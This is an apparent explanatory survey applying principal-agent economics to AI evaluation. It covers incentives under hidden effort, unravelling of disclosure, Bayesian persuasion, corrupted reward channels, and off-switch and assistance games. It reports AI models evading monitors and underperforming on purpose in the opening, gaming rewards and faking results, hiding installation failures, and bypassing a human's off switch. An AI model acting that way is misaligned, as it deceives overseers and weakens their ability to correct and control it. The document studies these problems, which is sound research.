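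OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra adds that the model can sometimes evade monitors when told to, and can underperform on purpose without detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mainly from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. That caveat is fair for evasion, but Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning appeared without any instruction to evade monitors.

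The loss of visibility also makes the favourable results harder to interpret. In simulations based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Assuming no false alarms, reduced detection could explain the whole improvement only if the monitor was 47% as likely to catch a case by Astra as one by Sol. A smaller drop in detection could explain part of it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had expressed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

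## Hidden actions and private information when goals conflict

In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator never considers what the agent wants. An evaluator who knows that the agent's aims differ from hers can account for this when deciding what to reward. Economists have studied this situation since around 1970 as the principal-agent problem, with the evaluator as the principal. For example, an insurer wants drivers to be careful, but a driver with full cover has less reason to be.

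The agent may have either of two advantages over the evaluator. In hidden action, the evaluator can't see what the agent does after they agree on terms, so he is tempted to cut corners. Economists call this moral hazard. In hidden information, the agent knows something relevant from the start that the evaluator doesn't, such as the condition of a car he is selling.

### Rewarding results when effort is out of sight

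Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A miner who works hard finds $2,000 worth of gold two times in three and $500 worth otherwise. If he shirks, he makes the larger find only one time in three. The owner can see how much gold he finds but not how hard he works. Under a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks, and the mine yields $1,000 on average. With a bonus of $b$ for a large find, working hard raises his expected pay by $b/3$, so he works hard if that is enough to compensate him for the effort. With a bonus of $100, the owner keeps about $1,433 on average.

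The bonus also exposes the miner to bad luck, because he misses it one time in three even when he works hard. If he were indifferent to risk, this would do no harm. As Holmström explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the owner could then rent him the mine for a fixed fee and let him keep whatever he finds, and he would work exactly as hard as the gold justifies. But most people dislike risk and want compensation for bearing it, so stronger incentives cost the owner more.

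Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, describes a repairman whose diligence determines how long a machine runs, on average, before breaking down. The owner earns 1 per unit of running time. If she could observe his diligence, she would pay him a fixed 1/4, and the machine would run for 1 unit on average. Because she sees only the running time $x$, the best she can do is pay him $(x/2 + 1/4)^2$, which is only 1/16 if the machine breaks down at once. Even with this incentive, the machine runs for only 1/2 unit on average. If the repairman's utility has half the weight of the owner's profit, their combined welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

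The general rule is easiest to see when the agent can choose only high or low effort. Let $f_H(x)$ and $f_L(x)$ be the probabilities of result $x$ under each, let $s(x)$ be the pay for that result, and let $u'$ be the value to the agent of a little more money. The best pay that induces high effort satisfies

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left(1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants. The left side rises with pay, because money matters less to a richer agent. The evaluator therefore pays more than a baseline for results that are likelier under high effort, and less for results that are likelier under low effort. She pays as if she were inferring how hard he worked, even though she already knows, having chosen the pay that makes him work hard. The rule can even pay less for a better result, if that result is typical of a lazy agent in good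 times.

### Which signals should affect the reward

Suppose the evaluator also observes a second signal $y$, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström proved in 1979 that she can use $y$ to write a contract that is better for both parties if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that $x$ does not. The signal is worthless when, for every action $a$,

$$P(x, y \mid a) = P(x \mid a)\,P(y \mid x)$$

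In this case, $y$ depends on the action only through $x$, so an evaluator who knows $x$ learns nothing more about the action from $y$. For example, suppose locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then evidence about whether the customer locked the door, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence, so the insurer should make the customer bear a fixed amount of any loss and pay the rest itself.

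This informativeness principle can justify tying pay to things that the agent doesn't control. A salesman doesn't control his colleagues' sales, but if everyone sold little this month, his own low sales are weaker evidence of low effort. Similarly, if the repairman's machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't service, the owner should find out which part failed and pay him more when it wasn't one of his.

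Even a very noisy signal is valuable if it is free. A small bonus tied to $y$ improves incentives in proportion to its size, but the burden of the added risk grows with the square of its size, so a small enough bonus is always worthwhile. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in the study of moral hazard. The principle doesn't give the size of the gain, and an evaluator who has to pay for the signal or can use only simple contracts may do better without it. Holmström uses Blackwell's order to rank signals in general.

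### When only part of the work is measurable

The informativeness principle concerns an agent with one task. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) study an agent who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the evaluator can measure more accurately than others. A strong reward for an easily measured task draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose a programmer spends $e_1$ hours a day writing features and $e_2$ hours checking them. His client can count the features but can't tell how well he has checked them. An hour of writing is worth 3 to her and an hour of checking is worth 4. The programmer enjoys some work, but each activity leaves him with less energy for the other. His cost is

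$$C(e_1, e_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1 e_2 - 6(e_1 + e_2)$$

If she pays him $\alpha$ for each hour's worth of features, he increases each activity until one more hour of it costs him as much as it earns:

$$e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2 - 6 = \alpha, \qquad e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1 - 6 = 0$$

The solution is $e_1 = 4 + \tfrac{4}{3}\alpha$ and $e_2 = 4 - \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha$.

| Reward $\alpha$ | Hours writing | Hours checking | Value to the client | Value minus his cost |
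|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 52 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 29.3 | 52.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 50 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The last column matters most because it shows the total value the client and programmer can share, while pay only moves money between them. This total exceeds the value to the client in the first three rows because the programmer gets satisfaction from the work. If writing were his only task, the client should pay the full value of each feature, 3. With checking also to do, paying 3 is worse than paying nothing per feature, because it halves the time he spends on checking.

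The best reward in this example is $3 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 1$. More generally, let the measured task be worth $p_1$ per hour and the unmeasured one $p_2$, and let $c$ be the amount by which an hour on one task raises the cost of an hour on the other. The best reward is then

$$\alpha^* = p_1 - c\,p_2$$

If checking were worth 6 per hour, the best reward per feature would be zero, even though the client can count features perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom offer this as an explanation of why firms often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. When $c$ is zero, the tasks don't interact and the client should pay the full 3. When $c$ is negative, the tasks are complements and she should pay more than 3. This would be the case if checking his work helped the programmer write the next feature.

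The client could also reward a noisy measure of checking, such as users' complaints. Holmström points out in his lecture that if writing and checking are equally tiring, the programmer will do both only if an hour of each earns the same. Because the measure is noisy, the client can offer only a weak reward for checking, so she must lower the reward for writing to match.

An agent may also raise the measure without doing anything useful. Suppose an hour of real work and an hour of faking each add 1 to the measure, but the real work is worth 1 and the faking is worth nothing. If $e_1$ hours of real work cost the agent $\tfrac{1}{2}e_1^2$ and $e_2$ hours of faking cost $\tfrac{k}{2}e_2^2$, the best reward per unit of the measure is $k/(k+1)$, and a share $1/(k+1)$ of the measured output is fake. When faking is as costly as working ($k = 1$), the evaluator should pay half of what real output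 is worth, and half of the measured output will still be fake. Paying less reduces both activities in the same proportion, so the fake share stays the same. To lower it, she has to make faking harder, as the researchers did when they drew lines in the scene so that the robot hand could no longer merely appear to grasp the object.

In his lecture, Holmström gives examples from firms and schools. Managers at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts for customers without telling them. After the United States introduced test-based incentives, investigators in Atlanta found cheating on a 2009 competency test at 44 of 56 schools and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers.

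### What silence reveals

An agent with private information can sometimes prove what he knows, and the evaluator then has to interpret whether he proves it or stays silent. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed in 1981 that a rational evaluator may then learn everything the agent knows without demanding proof.

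Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost, but he can't forge the proof. The buyer pays whatever she expects the quality to be. If no seller proved anything, she would pay the average, 2.5. Sellers with quality 3 or 4 would get more by proving it, so they do. A silent seller's product must then have quality 1 or 2, so the buyer pays 1.5 for it. The seller with quality 2 therefore also proves his quality. Only the seller with quality 1 stays silent, and the buyer pays him 1. Economists call this unravelling.

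If sellers can't prove quality, the best ones can be the first to leave the market instead of the first to identify themselves. Rauba and colleagues recall George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market. Suppose again that quality is 1 to 4 and that no owner sells for less than his car is worth. At a price of 2.5, the owners of cars worth 3 and 4 withdraw. The remaining cars are worth 1.5 on average, so the price falls to 1.5 and the owners of cars worth 2 withdraw as well.

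Unravelling may also stop early if proof is costly. Suppose proving quality costs the seller 0.8. A seller with quality 4 gets 3.2 by proving it, more than the 2.5 for staying silent. Silent sellers then get only 2, so a seller with quality 3 also does better by proving it, for 2.2. The amount for silence falls to 1.5, but a seller with quality 2 would get only 1.2 from proof, so sellers with qualities 1 and 2 stay silent. If the buyer instead assumed that silence meant quality 1, a seller with quality 2 would also prove it, because 1.2 is more than 1. The buyer's assumption would then be correct, so the same costs can support two outcomes, each of which confirms the buyer's beliefs.

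Silence is also harder to interpret if the agent may have nothing to show, a case that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose the seller has a test certificate only half the time, and the buyer can't tell whether he has one. Sellers with certificates for quality 3 or 4 show them, and everyone else stays silent. Of every 12 sellers, 6 have no certificate, with an average quality of 2.5, and 3 are hiding a certificate for quality 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5. The buyer pays silent sellers their average quality, about 2.17, so a seller who knows that his product is worth 1 gains about 1.17 by staying silent. Even if 90% of sellers have certificates, the buyer pays silent sellers about 1.46, so those with certificates for quality 1 still gain by hiding them.

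These calculations assume that the buyer reasons correctly about silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, a sender learned a secret number and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was higher, and the receiver earned more when it was closer to the truth. Senders showed high numbers and often withheld low ones. Many receivers guessed too high after silence, though repeated feedback made them more sceptical. On average, senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately, so withholding low numbers was a sensible response to it.

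In the NumPy example, the evaluator who rates an uninformative log at 4.5 makes the same mistake as these receivers. The usual remedy is to treat missing evidence as bad news, but this works only if she knows that the agent had evidence to give. An AI agent that reports no test results may have hidden a failure or never run the tests.

### How an agent can steer a rational evaluator

Even an evaluator who interprets every signal correctly can be at a disadvantage if the agent decides which signals exist. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this case with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and regards the two kinds of error as equally bad. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which tests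 to order and which witnesses to question, and must report the result truthfully.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would produce convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7. Of every 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 1/2, which is just enough for the judge to convict, assuming she convicts when guilt and innocence are equally likely. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent.

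The judge's beliefs are calibrated. Half of the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty, and all those she considers innocent are innocent. But the investigation doesn't help her. Her verdict is correct for the 40 defendants she acquits and the 30 guilty ones she convicts. That is 70 out of 100, the same number she would get right by acquitting everyone without looking at any evidence.

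The prosecutor's freedom has one limit, which comes from Bayes' rule. The judge's beliefs after the investigation, weighted by how often she holds them, must average to her belief beforehand:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$$

Suppose a share $q$ of defendants is guilty, with $q$ below 1/2. The prosecutor can lead the judge to any set of beliefs about guilt that averages to $q$, so he looks for the one that produces the most convictions. That set leaves her exactly 50% sure of guilt when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits. She then convicts a share $2q$ of defendants.

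The judge can defend herself if she commits to a higher standard of proof in advance. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants but only about 3.3 innocent ones, and her verdict is correct about 96.7% of the time. This works only if the prosecutor believes she will keep to it. If he brings her a case in which guilt is 60% likely, her best verdict is still to convict.

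The prosecutor also has to commit himself. He chooses the investigation before he knows the result, and he can't hide what it finds. If he could withhold results, the judge would have to interpret his silence, as the buyer does. An agent that writes its own tests and runs them in a log it can't edit is in much the same position as the prosecutor. The agent in the CUDA example is too, because it adds the instruction to discard errors before it knows whether the installation will fail.

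### When the agent can corrupt the reward signal

The prosecutor chooses a signal that the judge understands. An agent may instead reach a state in which the signal is simply wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1 and a corruption function $C_s$. The agent receives

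$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

A robot that maximises the observed reward $\hat R$ will stay in the shower, although its designers want a clean house. The faulty sensor causes this conflict of aims, even if the robot had no other aim to begin with.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a robot cannot, in general, maximise the true reward by treating the observed reward only as evidence of it. They measure a policy by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy.

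The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot spends each of ten hours either in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or baking cakes, where it reads 0. In one world, these readings are the true rewards. In the mirror world, the sensor gives the same readings, but the true reward is 0 for showering and 1 for baking. The robot can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends $h$ hours in the shower, it earns $h$ in the first world and $10 - h$ in the second. These add up to 10, so in at least one world it earns at most 5, when it could have earned 10. No policy can therefore guarantee a loss of less than 5, which is half the worst possible loss of 10.

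The agent here can't tell two worlds apart, which is the same difficulty the evaluator of the two hospitals faced. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between the observed and the true reward. They then consider a more favourable case, in which some states are known to be safe, at most a few of the others are corrupt, and high rewards are common. Even then, there are sets of possible worlds in which an agent that maximises observed reward and one that tries to infer the true reward both do almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, each agent can lose 0.99 per step in the long run, out of a maximum of 1.

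In these examples, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has no other reading to check a false one against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another, such as when a supervisor assesses the shower from the office. If at most $q$ states give corrupt readings, the agent can determine the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, because in the latter case most of the readings are correct. With one corrupt state, readings from three states are enough. The guarantee doesn't cover a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere, because it assumes that faults depend on where the agent is when it receives the reading.

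Another of their proposals is for the agent to choose at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of seeking the highest. If 100 states look good and two of them are corrupt, the agent picks a corrupt one 2% of the time, whereas an agent that seeks the highest reward may go straight to one. This helps only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### How far the economics applies to AI agents

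The same gaps in information arise with AI systems. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) compares an organisation that adopts a language model to an employer who can't fully know a worker's character before hiring him or verify his conduct afterwards. Rauba and colleagues apply the comparison to systems in which one AI agent supervises others and sees only part of their work. They add that a model's behaviour is hard to work out even from its internal parameters.

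The economics of pay carries over less well. A developer doesn't have to persuade a model to accept a job, and a higher reward in training costs her nothing. Training usually maximises average reward, so she doesn't have to compensate the agent for bearing risk. The trade-off between sharing risk and giving incentives, which is central to Holmström's 1979 paper, therefore largely disappears. A reward that is noisy but correct on average favours the same policies as an exact one, although training may take longer.

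In the economic model, hidden actions cause no loss when the agent is indifferent to risk, because he can receive the whole result, good or bad. But this assumes that both parties can observe the result. The evaluator of an AI agent often can't, so she has to reward something else, and the multitask problem remains even without the problem of risk.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI. They divide the quality of an agent's work into several dimensions, only some of which the evaluation covers. A parameter $\lambda$ measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the evaluator's real aims. Suppose two qualities are equally important, only one is measured, and the benefit from each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If $\lambda$ is 1/2 and the evaluation values the measured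 quality correctly, the agent acts as if the unmeasured one were worth only half as much. It puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality instead of the optimal 50%, which lowers the total value by about 5%.

Wang and Huang conclude that such distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality it evaluates, which is more than they prove. The evaluator's own objective in their model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent trained on that number would divide its effort perfectly. They also assume that the evaluation gives no weight to some of the qualities, and their proof depends on this. Distortion depends on whether the score responds to each quality in the right proportion, which is difficult to achieve when the evaluator can't observe some of them.

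They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and few evaluation budgets grow with the square of the number of tools. They propose to test this by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out, but they don't report running the experiment. Their most worrying claim, which they label a conjecture, is that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate.

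Another difference, which LaCroix (2026) argues for in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, is that an employee brings his own values to the job, whereas people specify an AI system's objective, and conflict can arise because nobody can specify it completely and correctly. Even a perfect specification would not remove the information gap between the agent and its evaluator.

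When an agent learns by reinforcement, its developers specify only the reward, and training produces the aims. The evaluator of an AI agent can therefore use training to change the agent's aims, while an employer can only pay a worker to act differently. But Holmström's model assumes that the principal knows the agent's utility function and can predict how he will respond to any contract. If the training signal was wrong in some situations, the developer doesn't know exactly what aims it produced, so she can't work out the right incentives in the same way.

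Aims can also diverge because of how a task ends. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when their budget runs out, so they never experience losses beyond it. Their example is an assistant that gains or loses a user's goodwill with each answer. A moderate answer gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If the assistant has 10 units of goodwill left and one answer to give, it can't lose more than 10, so it calculates averages of 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one. It chooses the detailed answer, and the human principal bears any loss beyond 10. Economists call this effect limited liability, and it can occur even when no money is involved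 and the agent doesn't dislike work.

### Do language models respond to incentives?

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models behave like the agents of economic theory when a prompt describes their payoffs. The model being tested can answer a question of its own for a payoff of 0.35. Or it can pay $k$ to discover a hazard that threatens another agent and warn that agent, which creates a benefit of 1 for the team. It receives a share $\alpha$ of this benefit, so warning the other agent is in its own interest only if

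$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

For every value of $k$ Malenfant used, the warning is worth more to the team than it costs. With scripted partners, three of the five models switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 looked for the hazard more than half the time at every share and cost.

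All five models identified the better-paying option at least 99.7% of the time, so a failure to understand the payoffs doesn't explain these differences. Fable still helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Opus helped in 46.3%. In some of their written explanations, the models acknowledged the private loss and put the other agent's safety first. Opus's figure also shows that a model with a small error in the estimated switching point doesn't necessarily follow its own interest throughout.

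Fable did not show the same generosity in the full game, where its partner was another autonomous agent. There it looked for the hazard in 55.6% of cases when looking was free, but in only 5.6% when looking cost 0.15. An evaluator who had inferred its aims from the scripted version would have predicted its behaviour in the full game badly. In both versions, the payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, and a model's response to such numbers may differ from how training on real rewards would change its behaviour.

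Malenfant also ran an experiment closer to training, in which an automatic method repeatedly rewrote Muse's instructions to improve its score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which agents paid to look for a hazard fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the version of the game used for this optimisation, the dangerous option always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern but kept the instructions, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. An evaluator who saw only the original success rate could not have told that the agents had almost stopped looking for hazards.

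## Hidden information when goals are shared

An agent that wants exactly what its human evaluator wants has no reason to cut corners or conceal its failures. The two can still do badly together because each sees only part of the situation. The agent may know that an action is safe when the evaluator thinks it is too risky to allow, or that it is dangerous when the evaluator sees no reason to step in.

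Researchers study such cases with assistance games, in which a human and an AI share one reward function that only the human knows. The reward at each step is $R(s, a_H, a_A; \theta)$, where $a_H$ and $a_A$ are the actions of the human and the AI, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants. The AI has to infer $\theta$ from her behaviour. RLHF is a restricted case in which she can only pick the better of two trajectories.

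Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Their version assumed that both players see the whole state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its game is a decentralised POMDP with two players and an extra parameter $\theta$.

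### The off-switch game

In the best-known assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a human can switch off an AI. The AI is considering a single action, worth $U$ to both players. It can act at once, shut itself down for a payoff of 0, or wait and let the human decide. The human knows $U$, but the AI does not.

Suppose the AI thinks that $U$ is 4 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 3.2, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. In general,

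$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

and the left side is strictly larger whenever $U$ may be either positive or negative. An AI that is unsure what a rational human wants therefore always does best to wait. If it were certain that $U$ was 4, it would gain nothing by waiting.

This result requires the human to know $U$, which depends on her wishes and on what the action will do. She may know her wishes perfectly and still misjudge the action because the AI has seen something she hasn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player receive a private observation of the state before the AI chooses.

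### The file deletion game

In their main example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI obtains code for the job from another agent. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI can tell which it is. Running the code has these payoffs for both players:

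| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files. Not running the code scores 0.

If the AI always waits, the human must decide based only on her version number. On version 1.0, running the code averages −1, so she blocks it. On version 2.0, it averages +2, so she allows it. The average payoff is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

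If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, while the human keeps the same rule, the average payoff rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. The extra 3/4 comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which would have worked but which the human had to block because she couldn't distinguish it from code that would crash her computer. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The AI therefore does best by bypassing her off switch half the time, even though it shares her goal completely and she makes no mistakes.

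If the AI could tell her which code it had, it could always wait, and the average payoff would be 2. Waiting can serve as a crude message, because a human who knows the AI's policy can infer that the code is modern when the AI asks for her decision.

The AI can always wait without loss if its observations are redundant, meaning that they add nothing about the state to what the human already sees. With $x$ for the AI's signal and $y$ for the human's, the condition is

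$$P(x \mid y, s) = P(x \mid y)$$

Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observations are redundant given the human's, some optimal pair of policies has the AI always wait. If the human's observations are redundant given the AI's, some optimal pair has the AI never wait. In both cases, the player with the better view can make every decision the other would have made, and neither needs to see the whole state. In the 2017 game, the AI could always defer to the human because she knows everything it knows and also her own preferences.

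Redundancy is a stricter condition than garbling, because a garbled signal with independent errors can still add a little information.

### More information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues show that an AI may defer to a human less often as she learns more, even though it can always defer to a human who sees everything it sees. In a variant of their game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the AI knows whether the code is type A or type B.

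| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the human sees only the first digit of her version number. If that digit is 1, running either type of code has a negative average payoff, so she blocks the code. She allows it on version 2.0. The AI's best policy is always to wait, and the average payoff is $(3 + 3)/6 = 1$.

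Then she learns her full version number. She can now allow code on version 1.1, where type B works, and still block it on version 1.0. If the AI has type A code, waiting no longer prevents the loss of 2 on version 1.1 and still gives up the gain of 1 on version 1.0. The AI therefore runs type A code itself and waits only with type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3. It would have risen only to 7/6 if the AI had kept waiting every time.

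Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. Suppose an AI that fixes bugs can also introduce new ones, so it helps novice programmers but may harm experts. Only the programmer knows her skill level. If the AI can tell whether her code has few, some or many bugs, the best policy is to go ahead without deferring to her only when there are many. If it can tell only whether there are more than a few, it goes ahead whenever there are, including in some cases where an expert would have stopped it.

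When the human and the AI follow the best pair of policies, better observations never lower their shared payoff. But better observations also allow new ways of dividing decisions between the two, and the best of these may require the AI to defer more often or less often. How often an AI defers is therefore a poor measure of how well the human is doing.

Limited communication can have the same effect. The next table is adapted from an example by Garber and colleagues. The AI sees the column, the human sees the row, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

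| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the AI does best by waiting every time, and the human allows the action only in row 4, which gives an average of 2.5. If the AI can send one of two messages, it uses them to distinguish case 1 from case 2 and acts alone in case 3, which raises the average to about 3.29. With three messages, it can report exactly what it sees, so it can go back to always waiting, and the average rises to about 3.46.

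The original example has the equivalent of 1 where this table has 1.5. With that figure and two messages, an AI does equally well if it always waits and uses the same message for cases 2 and 3. The published proof overlooks this option, but changing the figure to 1.5 removes the tie, so the result itself holds. The drop in deference can also be much larger. If case 3 occurs 90% of the time and its payoffs are proportionally smaller, adding the second message takes the AI from always waiting to waiting 10% of the time.

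These results mostly don't depend on the human drawing subtle conclusions from being consulted. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores the fact that the AI has chosen to wait and decides from her own observation alone. The examples with the version numbers and the bugs come out the same way, but with this human, more information can also make the outcome worse, which is a new problem. For instance, once she knows her exact version, she may block all code on it because most code fails there, even when the AI has checked this code and waited because it works.

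These existence results prove that giving the human more information can reduce deference, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often this happens outside constructed examples.

### A robot that knows the shelf will fail

In the file deletion game, the AI bypasses a human who would have blocked useful work. The AI may also need the human to intervene when she is unwilling to. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 on average if it is giving way, since the load will then probably topple into the aisle.

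The operator puts the probability of a faulty bracket at 0.30, so she values the grasp at

$$0.70 \times 430 - 0.30 \times 840 = +49$$

The robot can go ahead or ask the operator first, and asking lowers their shared payoff by 100. If it asks, she can let it proceed or stop it. If she does not treat the request as evidence about the bracket, she lets it proceed, because she would stop it only if she thought the probability of a fault was above $430/(430 + 840)$, or about 0.34. The robot anticipates that asking would lose 100 without preventing the accident, so it goes ahead without asking. The stack falls, even though the robot knew it would and the operator would have wanted to prevent it.

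The robot and the operator can fix this by agreeing that the robot asks only when it has detected a fault. A request then raises the operator's probability of a fault from 0.30 to 1, and she stops the grasp. Her earlier estimate of the risk no longer affects whether the robot should ask. The decision now depends on whether she would object. The robot is unsure of this because some operators in Tong's model value the grasp even if the bracket is faulty. If $b$ is the probability that she would object, asking is worthwhile when $840b > 100$, or $b$ is above about 0.12. In the example $b$ is 0.5, so the agreement is worth $0.30 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96$ per proposed grasp.

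The sellers in the previous section had to prove their claims because every seller wanted a high price. The robot doesn't have to prove its claims, because it has no reason to ask when the shelf is sound. Asking then would cost 100 and might prevent a good grasp. But the operator has to know the robot's rule for asking and trust that it shares her goals. If she ignores its requests, the robot has no reason to make them, and she never learns that they would have been informative.

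The requests can change her decision without being perfectly reliable. Her initial estimate is so close to the threshold that she would respond even if the robot also asked in 80% of the safe cases. She would then stop so many good grasps that the agreement would do more harm than good.

The example also assumes that the robot can only proceed or ask. A robot that could cancel its own grasp would prevent this accident without any agreement, unless operators who don't mind the fault valued the grasp at more than 840. The robot needs to ask only when the human alone can judge whether a known danger is worth accepting.

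If the fault persists, an operator who ignores requests can still learn about it from accidents. A faulty bracket leads to a fallen stack or a dropped item in 90% of grasps and a sound one never does, so she finds out after about 1.1 bad grasps on average. Tong also considers an operator who acts on a request only from the next round on. A robot that asks whenever there is a fault then has one more bad grasp before she begins to stop it. If $b$ is above the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor (about 0.13 when that factor is 0.9), this policy is better than never asking. Tong doesn't compare it with learning from accidents, and the best policy over many rounds remains unknown.

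### When a helpful AI shows the human less

An AI can also influence what the human observes. Emmons and colleagues say that an action interferes with her observations if the AI has another action that, whatever she does, has the same effects on the state and the same immediate reward but gives her a strictly more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense. The definition compares only actions with the same results, so it doesn't count an AI as interfering when it gives the human less information in order to get better results.

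When an AI and a human share a goal, the AI often does best by revealing what it knows. Suppose the AI has to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 to her on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the AI turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best AI therefore reveals its failures. In Lang and colleagues' CUDA example, RLHF instead trained the agent to hide them.

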